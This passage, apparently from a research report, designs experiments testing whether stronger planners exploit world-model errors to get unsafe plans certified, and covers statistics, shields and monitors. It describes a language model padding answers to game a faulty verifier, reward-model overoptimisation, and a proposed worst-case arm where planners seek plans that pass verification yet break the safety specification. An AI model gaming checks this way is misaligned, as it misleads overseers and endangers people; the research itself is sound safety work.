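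Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, planners later lost between 0 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved. The share was at least 14 per cent in seven combinations and at most 8 per cent in the other six. It was highest for DINO-WM on the Wall task with MPPI, a search method related to the cross-entropy method that gives better candidates more weight. With the cross-entropy method on the same task, the share was 52 per cent for DINO-WM and 14 per cent for another model, JEPA-WM. The losses therefore depended on the world model as well as the search method.

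The model's predictions barely helped to identify failing plans, because the search had already selected plans that the model predicted would succeed. When a failing plan was paired with a successful one, the predicted cost identified the failing plan 51 per cent of the time on Wall and 55 per cent on Cube, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The distance from the plan's predicted end to the training data did no better than guessing, and the best of several other scores for unusual predictions reached 63 per cent. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the losses on Wall but not on Cube, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

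The round-trip check works because a plan includes its actions, which can be compared with the predicted results. A small separate network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. It estimates the sum rather than each action separately because many different sequences of five actions lead to the same next state. If the plan's actions don't add up to the estimated sum, the planner penalizes the plan.

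The check raised success on Wall after 30 iterations from 39 to 76 per cent and cut the share of solved problems later lost from 52 to 10 per cent. It made planning at most 3.1 per cent longer. But after 60 iterations, success on Wall with the check had fallen to 65 per cent. The longer search may have started to find plans that satisfied both the model and the check but still failed, though there was no similar drop on Cube.

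#### The error behind the failures

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. A model trained on both predicted that each action would change the agent's position by half the true amount, yet its error on validation data looked normal. The planner exploited the underestimate by choosing actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions raised success to 82 per cent and cut the share of lost problems to 5 per cent.

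A routine check had missed this natural error, which became more harmful as the planner searched longer. The result is a clear example of what critics of guaranteed safe AI worry about. But an audit of the data could have caught the error, and correcting it removed most of the effect, as proponents would expect.

However, these were learned models that nobody had certified, and no verifier checked the plans. The failures were missed goals, not safety violations such as hitting a person, which replanning can't undo. An agent can often recover from a missed goal by planning again. When Tian and colleagues allowed replanning on Wall and stopped each search after ten iterations, the ordinary planner succeeded 88 per cent of the time, almost the same as with the check.

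### When more search helps

More search can also greatly improve results with an imperfect model. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared a small search of 5 rounds of 64 candidates with a large one of 30 rounds of 300. On Push-T, where the planner has to push a T-shaped block into place, success with a single plan rose from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent. On Wall, with a version of DINO-WM from a different release, it rose from 16 to about 65 per cent.

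These results are consistent with the decline that Tian and colleagues found, since success on Wall also rose in their experiments before it fell. Zhang and Li tested only two budgets, so they could not have detected a peak between them. They also found that after the large search, the candidate with the best predicted score was no more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen one from the final round. The model's predictions could guide the search towards good plans but were no longer useful for choosing among those that remained.

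*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) worked out when more search should help. It distinguishes *search failures*, in which the planner never tries a good plan that the model would have ranked above those it tried, from *scoring failures*, in which the model ranks a bad plan above a good one. To tell them apart, the researchers took tasks with a known solution and compared the solution's predicted cost with those of the candidates the planner tried. With DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures on Push-T were search failures, while all 67 on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, were scoring failures.

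They then predicted that, in a search with four times as many candidates, lower predicted costs would go with lower real costs on Push-T, but that this link would be weak or absent on Metaworld. The predictions held for both models they tested, though for JEPA-WM the difference between the two environments could have been due to chance. With DINO-WM, the larger search raised successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, successes went from 45 to 43 out of 112, even though the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks.

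Jia and colleagues also kept the planner fixed and made the model worse by storing the numbers in its prediction network less precisely. On Push-T with DINO-WM, scoring failures made up 22 per cent of all failures at full precision, 80 per cent at 6 bits and 100 per cent at 3 bits. An experiment on certified models should test every planner at several levels of model error. With only one model, a flat curve might only mean that the model's errors were too small to matter at the planner strengths tested.

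### A gradient-based planner and safety violations

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, counted safety violations. A simulated robot had to drive to a series of goals without touching hazards, and the first violation ended the run. The world model, learned from recorded data, estimated the distance to the nearest hazard. A plan met the safety constraint, or *barrier*, if that estimate stayed above a margin and did not shrink too fast.

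Two of the planners, MPPI and the cross-entropy method, drew random sequences of actions and ranked unsafe ones below safe ones. The new planner used *successive convexification*, which starts from one plan and replaces the model near that plan with a straight-line approximation. It then solves the simpler problem exactly and repeats from the solution. Younger's main version got its starting plan from a small MPPI search.

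A planner that follows the model's gradients, such as successive convexification, might exploit the model's errors more efficiently than random sampling does. To test this, Younger compared the reward that the model predicted for each plan with the reward the robot received. The predictions were too high by about 2 for every planner, so there was no evidence that successive convexification exploited the model more than sampling did.

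This is useful but limited evidence against assuming that a more sophisticated planner must exploit the model more, because the comparison concerned reward, not safety. The method also stays fairly close to its starting plan, which may keep it away from the model's worst errors. When it started from its own previous plan instead of a sampled one, 58 per cent of runs ended in a violation, compared with 21 per cent for the main version. Younger also varied the planning horizon but trained a new model for each one, so the effect of the horizon can't be separated from the effect of the model.

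Younger ran the sampling planners with 512 sequences per round and with 128 times as many, which gives a rough test of planner strength. Some violations came without warning, meaning that no plan in the previous ten steps had failed the barrier. In 720 runs at each budget, the number of these violations rose from 5 to 7 for MPPI and from 6 to 13 for the cross-entropy method when the budget was larger. If the budget made no difference, 19 violations would split at least as unevenly as 6 and 13 about one time in six. The data are compatible both with no effect and with a doubling of violations without warning.

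These unwarned violations resemble false certificates, but nobody had proved the model sound. Younger calls a plan "certified" when, according to the learned model, it meets the barrier and no small change would improve it. The robot also made a new plan at every step, so it carried out only the first action of each. Most violations followed a plan that had already failed to meet the barrier. The planner had no backup for those cases, so the robot carried on.

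### Earlier curves from reward models

Researchers had measured the same rise and fall in language models several years earlier. A *reward model* is a neural network trained to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use it to improve a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a small model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

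When the planner picks the best of n answers, the true gain R fits the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from those the language model would normally give. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In this case the KL divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

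The distance grows very slowly with the number of candidates, from about 2.4 for 1,000 candidates to 3.2 for 60,000. If the gain peaked at 1,000 candidates, it would not return to zero until about 50 billion. In reinforcement learning, the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the system can move much further from its starting point. But Gao and colleagues warn against using this distance to compare methods, because reinforcement learning has to move further than best-of-n selection to produce the same effect.

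Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with 60,000, which is more convincing than fitting a curve afterwards. They also tested two sizes of language model. The larger one did not overoptimise more, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's. This counts against the idea that more capable systems exploit errors more, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately and that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

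*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that a similar formula fits training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of human-style preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest true gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In their theory, the number of candidates worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the data, and comparing more than that risks overoptimisation.

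But true reward does not always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This error does not change the ranking, so it does no harm however hard one searches. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that adding candidates can keep helping even when extreme scores are common, as long as correct answers dominate among the highest scores.

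In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), the effect of a larger search depended on the type of verifier. When a learned verifier chose among programs, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. When the verifier ran the programs, the true score was still rising at 2,048 candidates, where it reached 0.831. This supports the proponents' claim that a sound check can remain reliable under strong search. But running a program is close to observing the true environment, and a warehouse verifier can't observe a plan's result before the robot moves.

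### Separating strength from incentive

An incentive to look for the model's errors can make a planner more dangerous without making it stronger. An experiment should therefore run the same planners with the same budgets under three incentives.

In one arm, the planner ignores the verifier and looks for the fastest delivery according to the world model. The verifier checks the chosen plan afterwards. Any false certificates come from ordinary optimisation, as when Aguilar Martín's cart drove into the wall that was missing from the world model. If the rate of false certificates rises with the planner's strength, the critics' central claim holds without assuming deception or training against the verifier.

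In another arm, the planner is rewarded only for certified plans. Rejections can teach it which plans the verifier accepts, including unsafe ones that pass because the model is wrong. This arm is probably closest to commercial use, since a company would want a planner whose plans usually pass. Comparing it with the arm in which the planner ignores the verifier would show whether rewarding only certified plans makes the plans less safe. It might also make them safer, because the planner would learn to avoid dangers that the model describes correctly.

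*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment on explanations instead of plans. A program used ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, to decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's action. A language model had to name the features that determined the decision. Because there were only 124,416 possible situations, the researchers could compute the correct answer exactly. They trained the language model with faulty verifiers while an exact verifier recorded the model's true score.

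One faulty verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to fix the decision. Naming extra features can never make an answer fail that test, so the language model learned to pad its answers. In one case it named eight features when only three mattered. After 150 training steps, its score from the faulty verifier was 0.940, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. When the exact verifier supplied the reward instead, the true score rose to 0.871 on average. Some other faults did little or no harm, and the most damaging ones rewarded something the language model could easily do more of.

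Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this before training by measuring how often each verifier preferred the worse of two answers and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Experimenters who have the exact simulator could examine a world model in a similar way, but without it they would miss some faults. Leaving one rule out of the decision program changed 10 per cent of its decisions, and only a check that had the complete program could have revealed this. The errors in this experiment were in the verifiers' scoring, so the experiment shows how training can exploit a flawed check, but not how often a planner would find flaws in a certified world model.

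In the worst-case arm, the experimenters tell the planner to find plans that pass the verifier but violate the specification in the true environment. Speed no longer matters, so the planner can also use errors that make a plan slow or pointless. This arm estimates how many exploitable errors a planner of that strength can find. The experimenters should run it both with and without giving the planner access to the exact simulator. A planner with access can test its guesses and will find more errors, while one without access has to infer from general knowledge where the model is likely to be wrong, as a real AI system would before acting in the physical world.

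If the worst-case planner finds many false certificates while the planner that ignores the verifier produces none, the model has errors that ordinary planning doesn't reach. Such a model might be good enough for a trusted planner. But guaranteed safe AI is appealing because nobody has to trust the planner, so the worst-case arm is the test of the proposal's strongest claim.

When a planner finds no errors, the result is harder to interpret, especially if the planner is a language model, which might refuse the task or make little effort. Experimenters can check for this by planting a few errors in the world model that a planner of that strength should find. If it finds only those, its failure to find others is some evidence in the world model's favor. If it misses the planted errors too, the search was too weak or involved too little effort to count as a worst case.

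## Counting undetected unsafe plans

Two researchers can count the same failures and still disagree about whether stronger planners are more dangerous, because they divide by different totals. Suppose a planner attempts T tasks and gets C plans certified, at most one per task. F of the certificates are false, and the plans complete W units of useful work, such as parts delivered across the warehouse. The experimenters can report three rates:

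- F / C, false certificates per certified plan
- F / T, false certificates per task attempted
- F / W, false certificates per unit of useful work

The invented figures below are for three planners that each attempt 1,000 tasks with the same world model and verifier.

| Planner | Plans certified | False certificates | Parts delivered | Per certified plan | Per task | Per 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
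| Weak | 200 | 8 | 400 | 4% | 0.8% | 20 |
| Medium | 500 | 18 | 1,200 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 15 |
| Strong | 900 | 27 | 2,700 | 3% | 2.7% | 10 |

Certificates for the strong planner's plans are slightly more reliable than those for the weak planner's. But the strong planner gets so many more plans certified that it produces over three times as many false certificates on the same number of tasks. It also does more work. To deliver 2,700 parts, the weak planner would need 6,750 tasks and produce 54 false certificates instead of 27.

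Designers of image classifiers that may decline to answer face the same choice. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) distinguish *selective risk*, the failures per accepted answer, from *generalized risk*, the failures per case attempted. Generalized risk equals selective risk times the share of cases accepted. They consider selective risk useful for telling a patient how far to trust an accepted diagnosis, but prefer generalized risk for comparing whole systems.

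The number of undetected unsafe plans per task is the best basis for comparing planners, because the experimenters choose the tasks and the planner can't change how many there are. The rate per certified plan is also worth reporting because it measures how far anyone should trust a certificate. The choice of denominator makes a difference in real data too. Tian and colleagues' planner solved and then lost 64 Wall problems, which were 52 per cent of those it had solved at some point but 43 per cent of those it attempted.

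The experimenters replace F with U, the number of unsafe plans that get past every safeguard undetected. If a runtime monitor stops 20 of the strong planner's 27 unsafe plans in time, U is 7 and the rate per task is 0.7 per cent. The monitor may also stop some safe deliveries, which would lower W.

These rates treat a wheel that crosses the line in an empty zone like a collision that breaks someone's leg. A severity-weighted rate gives each undetected unsafe plan a weight s, adds the weights and divides by the number of tasks:

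(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_U) / T.

If an empty-zone crossing has a weight of 1 and a serious injury has a weight of 1,000, thirty crossings add up to 30, while three crossings and one injury add up to 1,003. The weights are a value judgement, so the experimenters should fix them in advance and publish the number of failures at each level of severity. As *Towards Safe World Models* points out, fewer minor contacts do not improve safety if a catastrophe becomes more likely.

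### Finding out what really happened

The experimenters have to run every certified plan in the true environment, because running only the suspicious ones would miss the failures that nobody suspected. They should run each plan once with the later safeguards switched off, to count false certificates, and once with them on, to count undetected unsafe plans.

Measuring how often a safety checker predicts that an unsafe action is safe requires a log that pairs the predicted risk, the monitor's decision and the outcome for every run. Few existing tests collect these records. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, found no public benchmark that measured this rate.

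If the true environment is random, one run isn't enough to classify a plan. A plan that violates the specification in 1 per cent of runs has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs and a 95 per cent chance in 300. Because more runs reveal more plans with at least one violation, every plan needs to be run the same number of times, whichever planner made it. The effect can be large. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took only its most probable answer, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

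Certificates that state a probability need a different test. If the verifier certifies that a plan's risk is at most 1 per cent, a single violation does not show that the certificate is false. But if the plan causes 25 violations in 1,000 runs, the certificate is almost certainly false, because a plan within the bound would cause that many in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests.

Testing 10,000 plans 1,000 times each would take ten million runs, so the experimenters could first run each plan once and count the violations. If each plan has a certified risk of at most 0.1 per cent, they should expect no more than ten. Forty would show that some of the certificates are false. However, the total can be low even if a few plans are disastrous. Five plans that always fail would cause only five violations if the rest were safe. The experimenters should therefore rerun every plan that failed and judge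 it on the new runs alone.

A separate program should decide whether each run violated the specification, and neither the planner nor the verifier should have access to its code. A planner that could read the code might learn which violations the program misses. Sharing code between the verifier and this program is a risk even if the planner does nothing strategic. If both measure the robot's position from its centre, both will pass a plan that leaves the robot's front edge 30 centimetres inside a forbidden zone.

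*Towards Safe World Models* uses the term *evaluation oracle* for whatever decides the correct answer, and recommends stating which aspects of reality the oracle leaves out. Such omissions are a small problem in an experiment on seeded errors, because the original simulator is the true environment by definition. In a field trial, sensors can record position and force but may miss damage that appears later.

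### Assigning a failure to its cause

An unsafe plan may get through because of an error in the world model, but also because of a fault in the specification, the verifier or the execution of the plan. *Towards Safe World Models* divides the operation of a system that uses a world model into six stages: gathering data, estimating the current state of its surroundings, predicting what each action would lead to, choosing a plan, carrying it out and learning from the result. The survey assigns each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and treats the later stages as ones the error passed through.

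The warehouse robot's overrun would count as a data failure, because the engineers had measured the coated strip only on a dry day. The error then affected the predicted stopping distance, the choice of route and the robot's movement. According to the survey, a collision alone does not show which of these went wrong first, and the cause remains unresolved if the records are not enough to identify it.

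With an exact simulator, experimenters can replace one part of the system at a time with a version known to be correct and see whether the failure would still have happened. They can learn more this way than by inspecting records. They have to keep the plan fixed during these swaps, because a planner with a different model would probably propose a different plan.

| Part | Exact replacement | Sign that the part was at fault |
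|---|---|---|
| World model | The original simulator | The verifier now rejects the plan |
| Verifier | An exhaustive check against the same world model | The check finds a violation that the verifier missed |
| Execution | Commands that take effect exactly as planned | The robot stays out of the zone |
| Specification | A full list of the harms that matter | The verifier now rejects the plan |

Plans that do harm only because of a gap in the specification, like the one that parks the robot in front of a fire exit, belong in a separate count.

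Replacing one part at a time with an exact version can make two faulty parts both look sound. Suppose the world model has the wrong braking figure for the coated strip, and the verifier has a bug that makes it skip that strip. With the exact model, the verifier still skips the strip and passes the plan. An exhaustive check against the faulty model also passes it, because the model predicts a safe stop. The plan fails the check only when both parts are replaced. Four parts have 16 combinations of original and exact versions, so the experimenters can try them all on every failure.

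The log also has to record the action the robot carried out, not just the planned one. If a monitor replaced "keep driving" with "brake", someone who reads only the plan will conclude that the model wrongly predicted the result of driving on. Retraining on that record would add a new error to the model.

A failure caused by the world model does not show that the planner exploited the model, since a planner that chose routes at random would also occasionally cross the wet strip. To test for exploitation, experimenters can compare the failure rate of the chosen plans with that of certified plans drawn at random. They can also check whether the failing plan had a better predicted score than a working plan. Tian and colleagues made this second check on problems where a planner had found a working plan and then replaced it with a failing one. The model predicted a better score for the failing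 plan in every pair they could compare, 61 on the Wall task and 21 on Cube.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* tests whether a world model is good enough for planning. If a model fails, the test's separate terms show whether the model's error is too large, the planner strays too far from the training data, or the predicted gain is too small. This could help in field trials, where there is no exact model to swap in, but the terms are estimates.

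### How many plans to run

If the true failure rate is r, the probability that n independent plans are all safe is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, so an experiment with no failures shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces this "rule of three" in medical literature to 1975 and describes its use in drug regulation. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

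After 5,000 safe deliveries, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.06 per cent. A warehouse making 10,000 deliveries a day might then have six unsafe ones. The limit also holds only if the experimenters would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a drug trial looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. A judging program that checked the robot's position once a second could miss a brief crossing, since the robot can travel two metres between checks.

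Comparing two planners takes more plans than bounding the rate of one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each planner needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

plans. Telling 1 per cent from 2 per cent takes about 2,300 plans per planner, and telling 0.1 per cent from 0.2 per cent takes about 23,500. A study with a few hundred plans per planner could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

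These formulas assume that the results are independent, but several plans for the same hall are likely to fail together if its layout leads fast routes over the strip. The same problem arose in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a medical study that ran each case 20 times. The study used a *mixed-effects* logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each case its own baseline risk, and tested for an effect by comparing the model's fit with and without the experimental condition. This test remains reliable when failure rates are close to zero.

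### Reaching rarer failures

Direct counting becomes impractical when failures are very rare. *Importance sampling* makes the dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so. If the conditions x normally have probability p(x) and the experimenters draw them with probability q(x) instead, they estimate the failure rate from k runs as

(1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

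where h is 1 if the run ends in a violation and 0 if it does not.

For example, rain might wet the strip in one run out of 1,000. The experimenters simulate rain in half of the runs, so each rainy run gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of 1,000 runs end in a violation, all in the rain, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.02 per cent. In ordinary weather, 1,000 runs would probably have included no violations. Angell and colleagues used the same method on language models, making them more harmful and then reweighting the answers, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

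The method requires that q(x) be above zero wherever a failure can normally happen. In practice, the estimate can be just as wrong if q(x) is above zero but tiny in some of those places. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that an estimate can miss a whole region of failures while its measured error looks reasonable. Suppose that a disturbance follows a standard bell curve and causes a failure if it is above 4 or below −3. An experimenter who knows only about the upper region draws samples centred on 4 and gets an estimate of about 0.003 per cent. The true rate is about 0.14 per cent, more than forty times as high, because most failures are below −3, where the samples almost never fall.

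This is a form of the critics' objection to world models, since the experimenters make rain more common only if they have thought of rain. Arief and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles the proponents' answer. They learn a region that contains all the failures and estimate its probability, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of an estimate that may be misleading. The bound is guaranteed only if an assumption about the shape of the failure region holds.

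If the planner is a language model, the experimenters can amplify the planner's own failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model given extra training to write secure code. Two thousand runs with and without the training typically produced no failures in either version, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had helped. They then reversed the effect of the training until failures became common, measured the failure rate there and extrapolated back. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Importance sampling was more accurate when all failures took the same form, but was sometimes far off when they took several forms.

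Neither method is easy to apply to a planner that returns the fastest of 10,000 candidates, because the probability of it returning a particular plan is hard to calculate. Importance sampling is better suited to randomness in the environment, such as the weather, because the experimenters set those probabilities themselves.

Experimenters could also search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail in simulation. Its test case was a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. A "differential" version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Experimenters could adapt this version to look for disturbances that make a certified plan fail in the exact simulator but not in the world model.

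A stress test that searches for failures can find one that a million random runs would miss, but it does not show how often failures occur. If it finds none, the rule of three does not apply, because the runs were not a random sample. The experimenters should keep failures from stress tests out of the main count. Otherwise, a planner could look more dangerous only because they searched harder for its failures.

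### The slope as the main statistic

The main statistic should use the results from all the planners. Let p be the probability of an undetected unsafe plan and S the planner's strength. The *odds* of an undetected unsafe plan are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The experimenters fit the line

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + β ln S,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope β measures how fast the danger grows with planner strength, and α sets the overall level. If β is zero, strength makes no difference. If it is 0.3, a planner ten times as strong has about twice the odds (10^0.3), and if it is 1, ten times the odds. A negative slope means that stronger planners are safer.

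Using odds keeps the fitted probability between 0 and 1, and using the logarithm of strength suits quantities such as the number of candidates, which may range from one to 10,000. The slope β depends on how strength is measured, so a slope for the number of candidates is not comparable with one for METR's time horizon.

A straight line may also fit badly. In the extreme case where an error ranks an unsafe plan above every safe one, the slope is close to 1 while failures are rare and steepens as they become common. A flaw that appears only at a horizon of twelve moves makes the failure rate jump, and the fitted slope β would spread that jump over the whole range. The experimenters should therefore publish the failure rate at each planner strength along with the slope.

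### A worked trial with invented numbers

Suppose the experimenters remove the effect of rain from a copy of a warehouse simulator and use the copy as the world model. The planner draws N certified plans at random and executes the one with the shortest predicted time. N measures the planner's strength, and the experimenters set it to 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. They also vary the fraction of randomly drawn certified plans that are unsafe, from one in 100 to one in 100,000, by moving the strip farther from the usual routes.

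They run 2,000 plans for each of the 20 combinations, 40,000 in total. Each plan is for a different, randomly generated hall, so the results are independent. Every task ends with a certified plan, so the rate per task equals the rate per certified plan. Because there is no runtime monitor, every false certificate counts as an undetected unsafe plan. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Unsafe share of random certified plans | N = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
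|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17 | 44 | 71 | 155 | 273 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 29 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a control, the experimenters run 10,000 plans from the strongest planner with an unchanged copy of the simulator as the world model. None is unsafe, so faults in the verifier or the test equipment cause false certificates in fewer than 0.03 per cent of plans.

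The experimenters fit one slope to the whole table but give each row its own α, since a rarer error starts from a lower rate. The fitted slope is 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.33), so each tenfold increase in the number of candidates roughly doubles the odds of an unsafe plan. In the top row, the odds rise by factors of 2.6, 1.6, 2.3 and 1.9 from one strength to the next, with no clear sign that the slope changes as the planner gets stronger.

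Almost 90 per cent of the information about the slope comes from the top row, because it contains most of the failures. The second row alone gives a slope of about 0.29, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The third row has only six failures and gives an interval from about zero to 0.6. All three rows are compatible with a common slope, but the evidence for it is weak where errors are rarest.

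The bottom row contributes nothing to the slope. It also does not show that the strongest planner is safe, since no failures in 2,000 plans is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.15 per cent. In the other rows, the strongest planner's failures fall from 273 to 29 to 3 as the error becomes ten times rarer at each step. If that pattern continued, the planner would fail about 0.3 times in 2,000 plans in the bottom row, or once in nearly 7,000.

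The narrow interval around 0.30 also accounts for only one kind of error. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between a system's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions and its accuracy on the wider population of such questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of it.

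If the experimenters repeated the trial with ten kinds of error, the slopes might average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95 per cent interval for the average slope across errors of that sort would then run from 0.16 to 0.44. Running more plans for each error would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty would come from differences between the errors. Using the extra runs to test new kinds of error would narrow it more.

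## Adding the safeguards that proponents propose

Proponents have never proposed relying on a world model and a verifier alone, so they could fairly object to a real trial that, like the invented one, had no runtime monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that use learned controllers, argues that testing and verification before deployment always leave a gap, partly because models are incomplete. It recommends letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety case still hold.

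Experimenters can test five such safeguards by switching each one on and off with the same world model and planners.

| Safeguard | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Wider uncertainty ranges | One figure for each quantity | A range, tested at several widths |
| Short verified horizon | The verifier approves the whole plan at once | It approves a few seconds at a time, using fresh observations |
| Black-box simplex | The verifier checks the planner's full plan | It checks that a backup controller could still bring the robot to safety |
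| Runtime monitor | The robot follows the plan whatever happens | A backup takes over when observations and predictions disagree |
| Limited choice | The planner may pick any certified plan | A trusted program narrows the choice |

Testing every combination of the five safeguards would take 32 arms at each planner strength, but twelve arms give most of the information: one with no safeguards, five with a single safeguard, five with all but one, and one with all five. The all-but-one arms are included because a safeguard may look powerful alone and still add nothing to the other four.

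### Ranges estimated from data

Builders can set the width of a range from data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability of an event lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of its observed frequency in n independent trials, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. If the warehouse robot skids in 100 of 1,000 stops, the builders can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a skid is between 5.7 and 14.3 per cent. They need four times as many stops to halve the width.

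*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ranges like this to build a *shield*, a verified filter that blocks unsafe actions by a learning agent. The ranges contain the true model with a chosen confidence, and the shield blocks fewer actions as data accumulate. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) describe an action whose risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent when the limit is 20. A robust shield blocks the action because the risk could be as high as 30 per cent, while an optimistic shield allows it because the risk could be as low as 10.

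These ranges cover uncertainty about how likely each listed outcome is. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the builders know which states can follow each action and lack only the probabilities. The wall that Aguilar Martín left out of the cart model would be missing from the list, so widening the ranges would not add it. Data from 1,000 stops on dry days also would not give a valid range for wet days.

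### What shields have achieved

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) tested an early version on a simulated fork-lift truck. They learned how the other vehicles in the warehouse tended to move, computed the collision risk of each action and used a shield to block actions that were much riskier than the safest one available. Without a shield, the truck completed 16 per cent of its training runs. With a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit, it completed 71 per cent. In Pac-Man, a shield that looked ten steps ahead raised the share of wins from 4 to 84 per cent in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, because the ghosts could slowly surround it.

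Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, recomputed a shield each time the agent relearned its model. The shield allowed an action only if a safe continuation existed in the model, so violations could come only from errors in the model. It averaged 73 per cent fewer violations over ten tasks than a shield based on a neural network's estimates of risk. On one obstacle course it had 2 violations, against 124 for the neural shield. On another it had 1,861, slightly more than the neural shield's 1,773, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to a simplified version of the model and a limited lookahead. These counts are weak evidence of how well a shield would work with a carefully built model, because the agent started with no model and nobody audited the ones it learned.

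In the most relevant comparison, Brorholt and colleagues tested a shield computed from a learned model against an "oracle" shield computed in the same way from the true model, so any difference between the two came from the model. In most of their five environments, the two shields led to about the same number of violations during training. In one environment, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Its final policy was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of runs without a shield, 4.5 per cent with the oracle and about 4 per cent with the learned shield. The learned shield was therefore about as safe as the oracle, but it made the agent less useful, which scored 8.3 with the learned shield and 19.9 with the oracle.

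This is encouraging for the proponents, though the list of possible outcomes was complete and the agent was a simple learner of fixed strength. Caution also backfired in one environment, an aircraft-avoidance task, where the robust shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route because unexplored routes looked riskier.

### Short horizons and delayed harm

Approving a plan for only a short time limits errors that build up gradually, as expected from the safe-horizon theorem. If the robot's wheels slip by 1 per cent, after 100 metres it is a metre from its predicted position. If the verifier starts again from a measured position every ten metres, the error never exceeds ten centimetres.

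The verifier could approve the safe first steps of a plan that leads to harm later. Brorholt and colleagues varied how many steps ahead their shield checked. In their "crossroads" environment, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state.

| Steps checked ahead | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity well: unsafe runs | Gravity well: reward |
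|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
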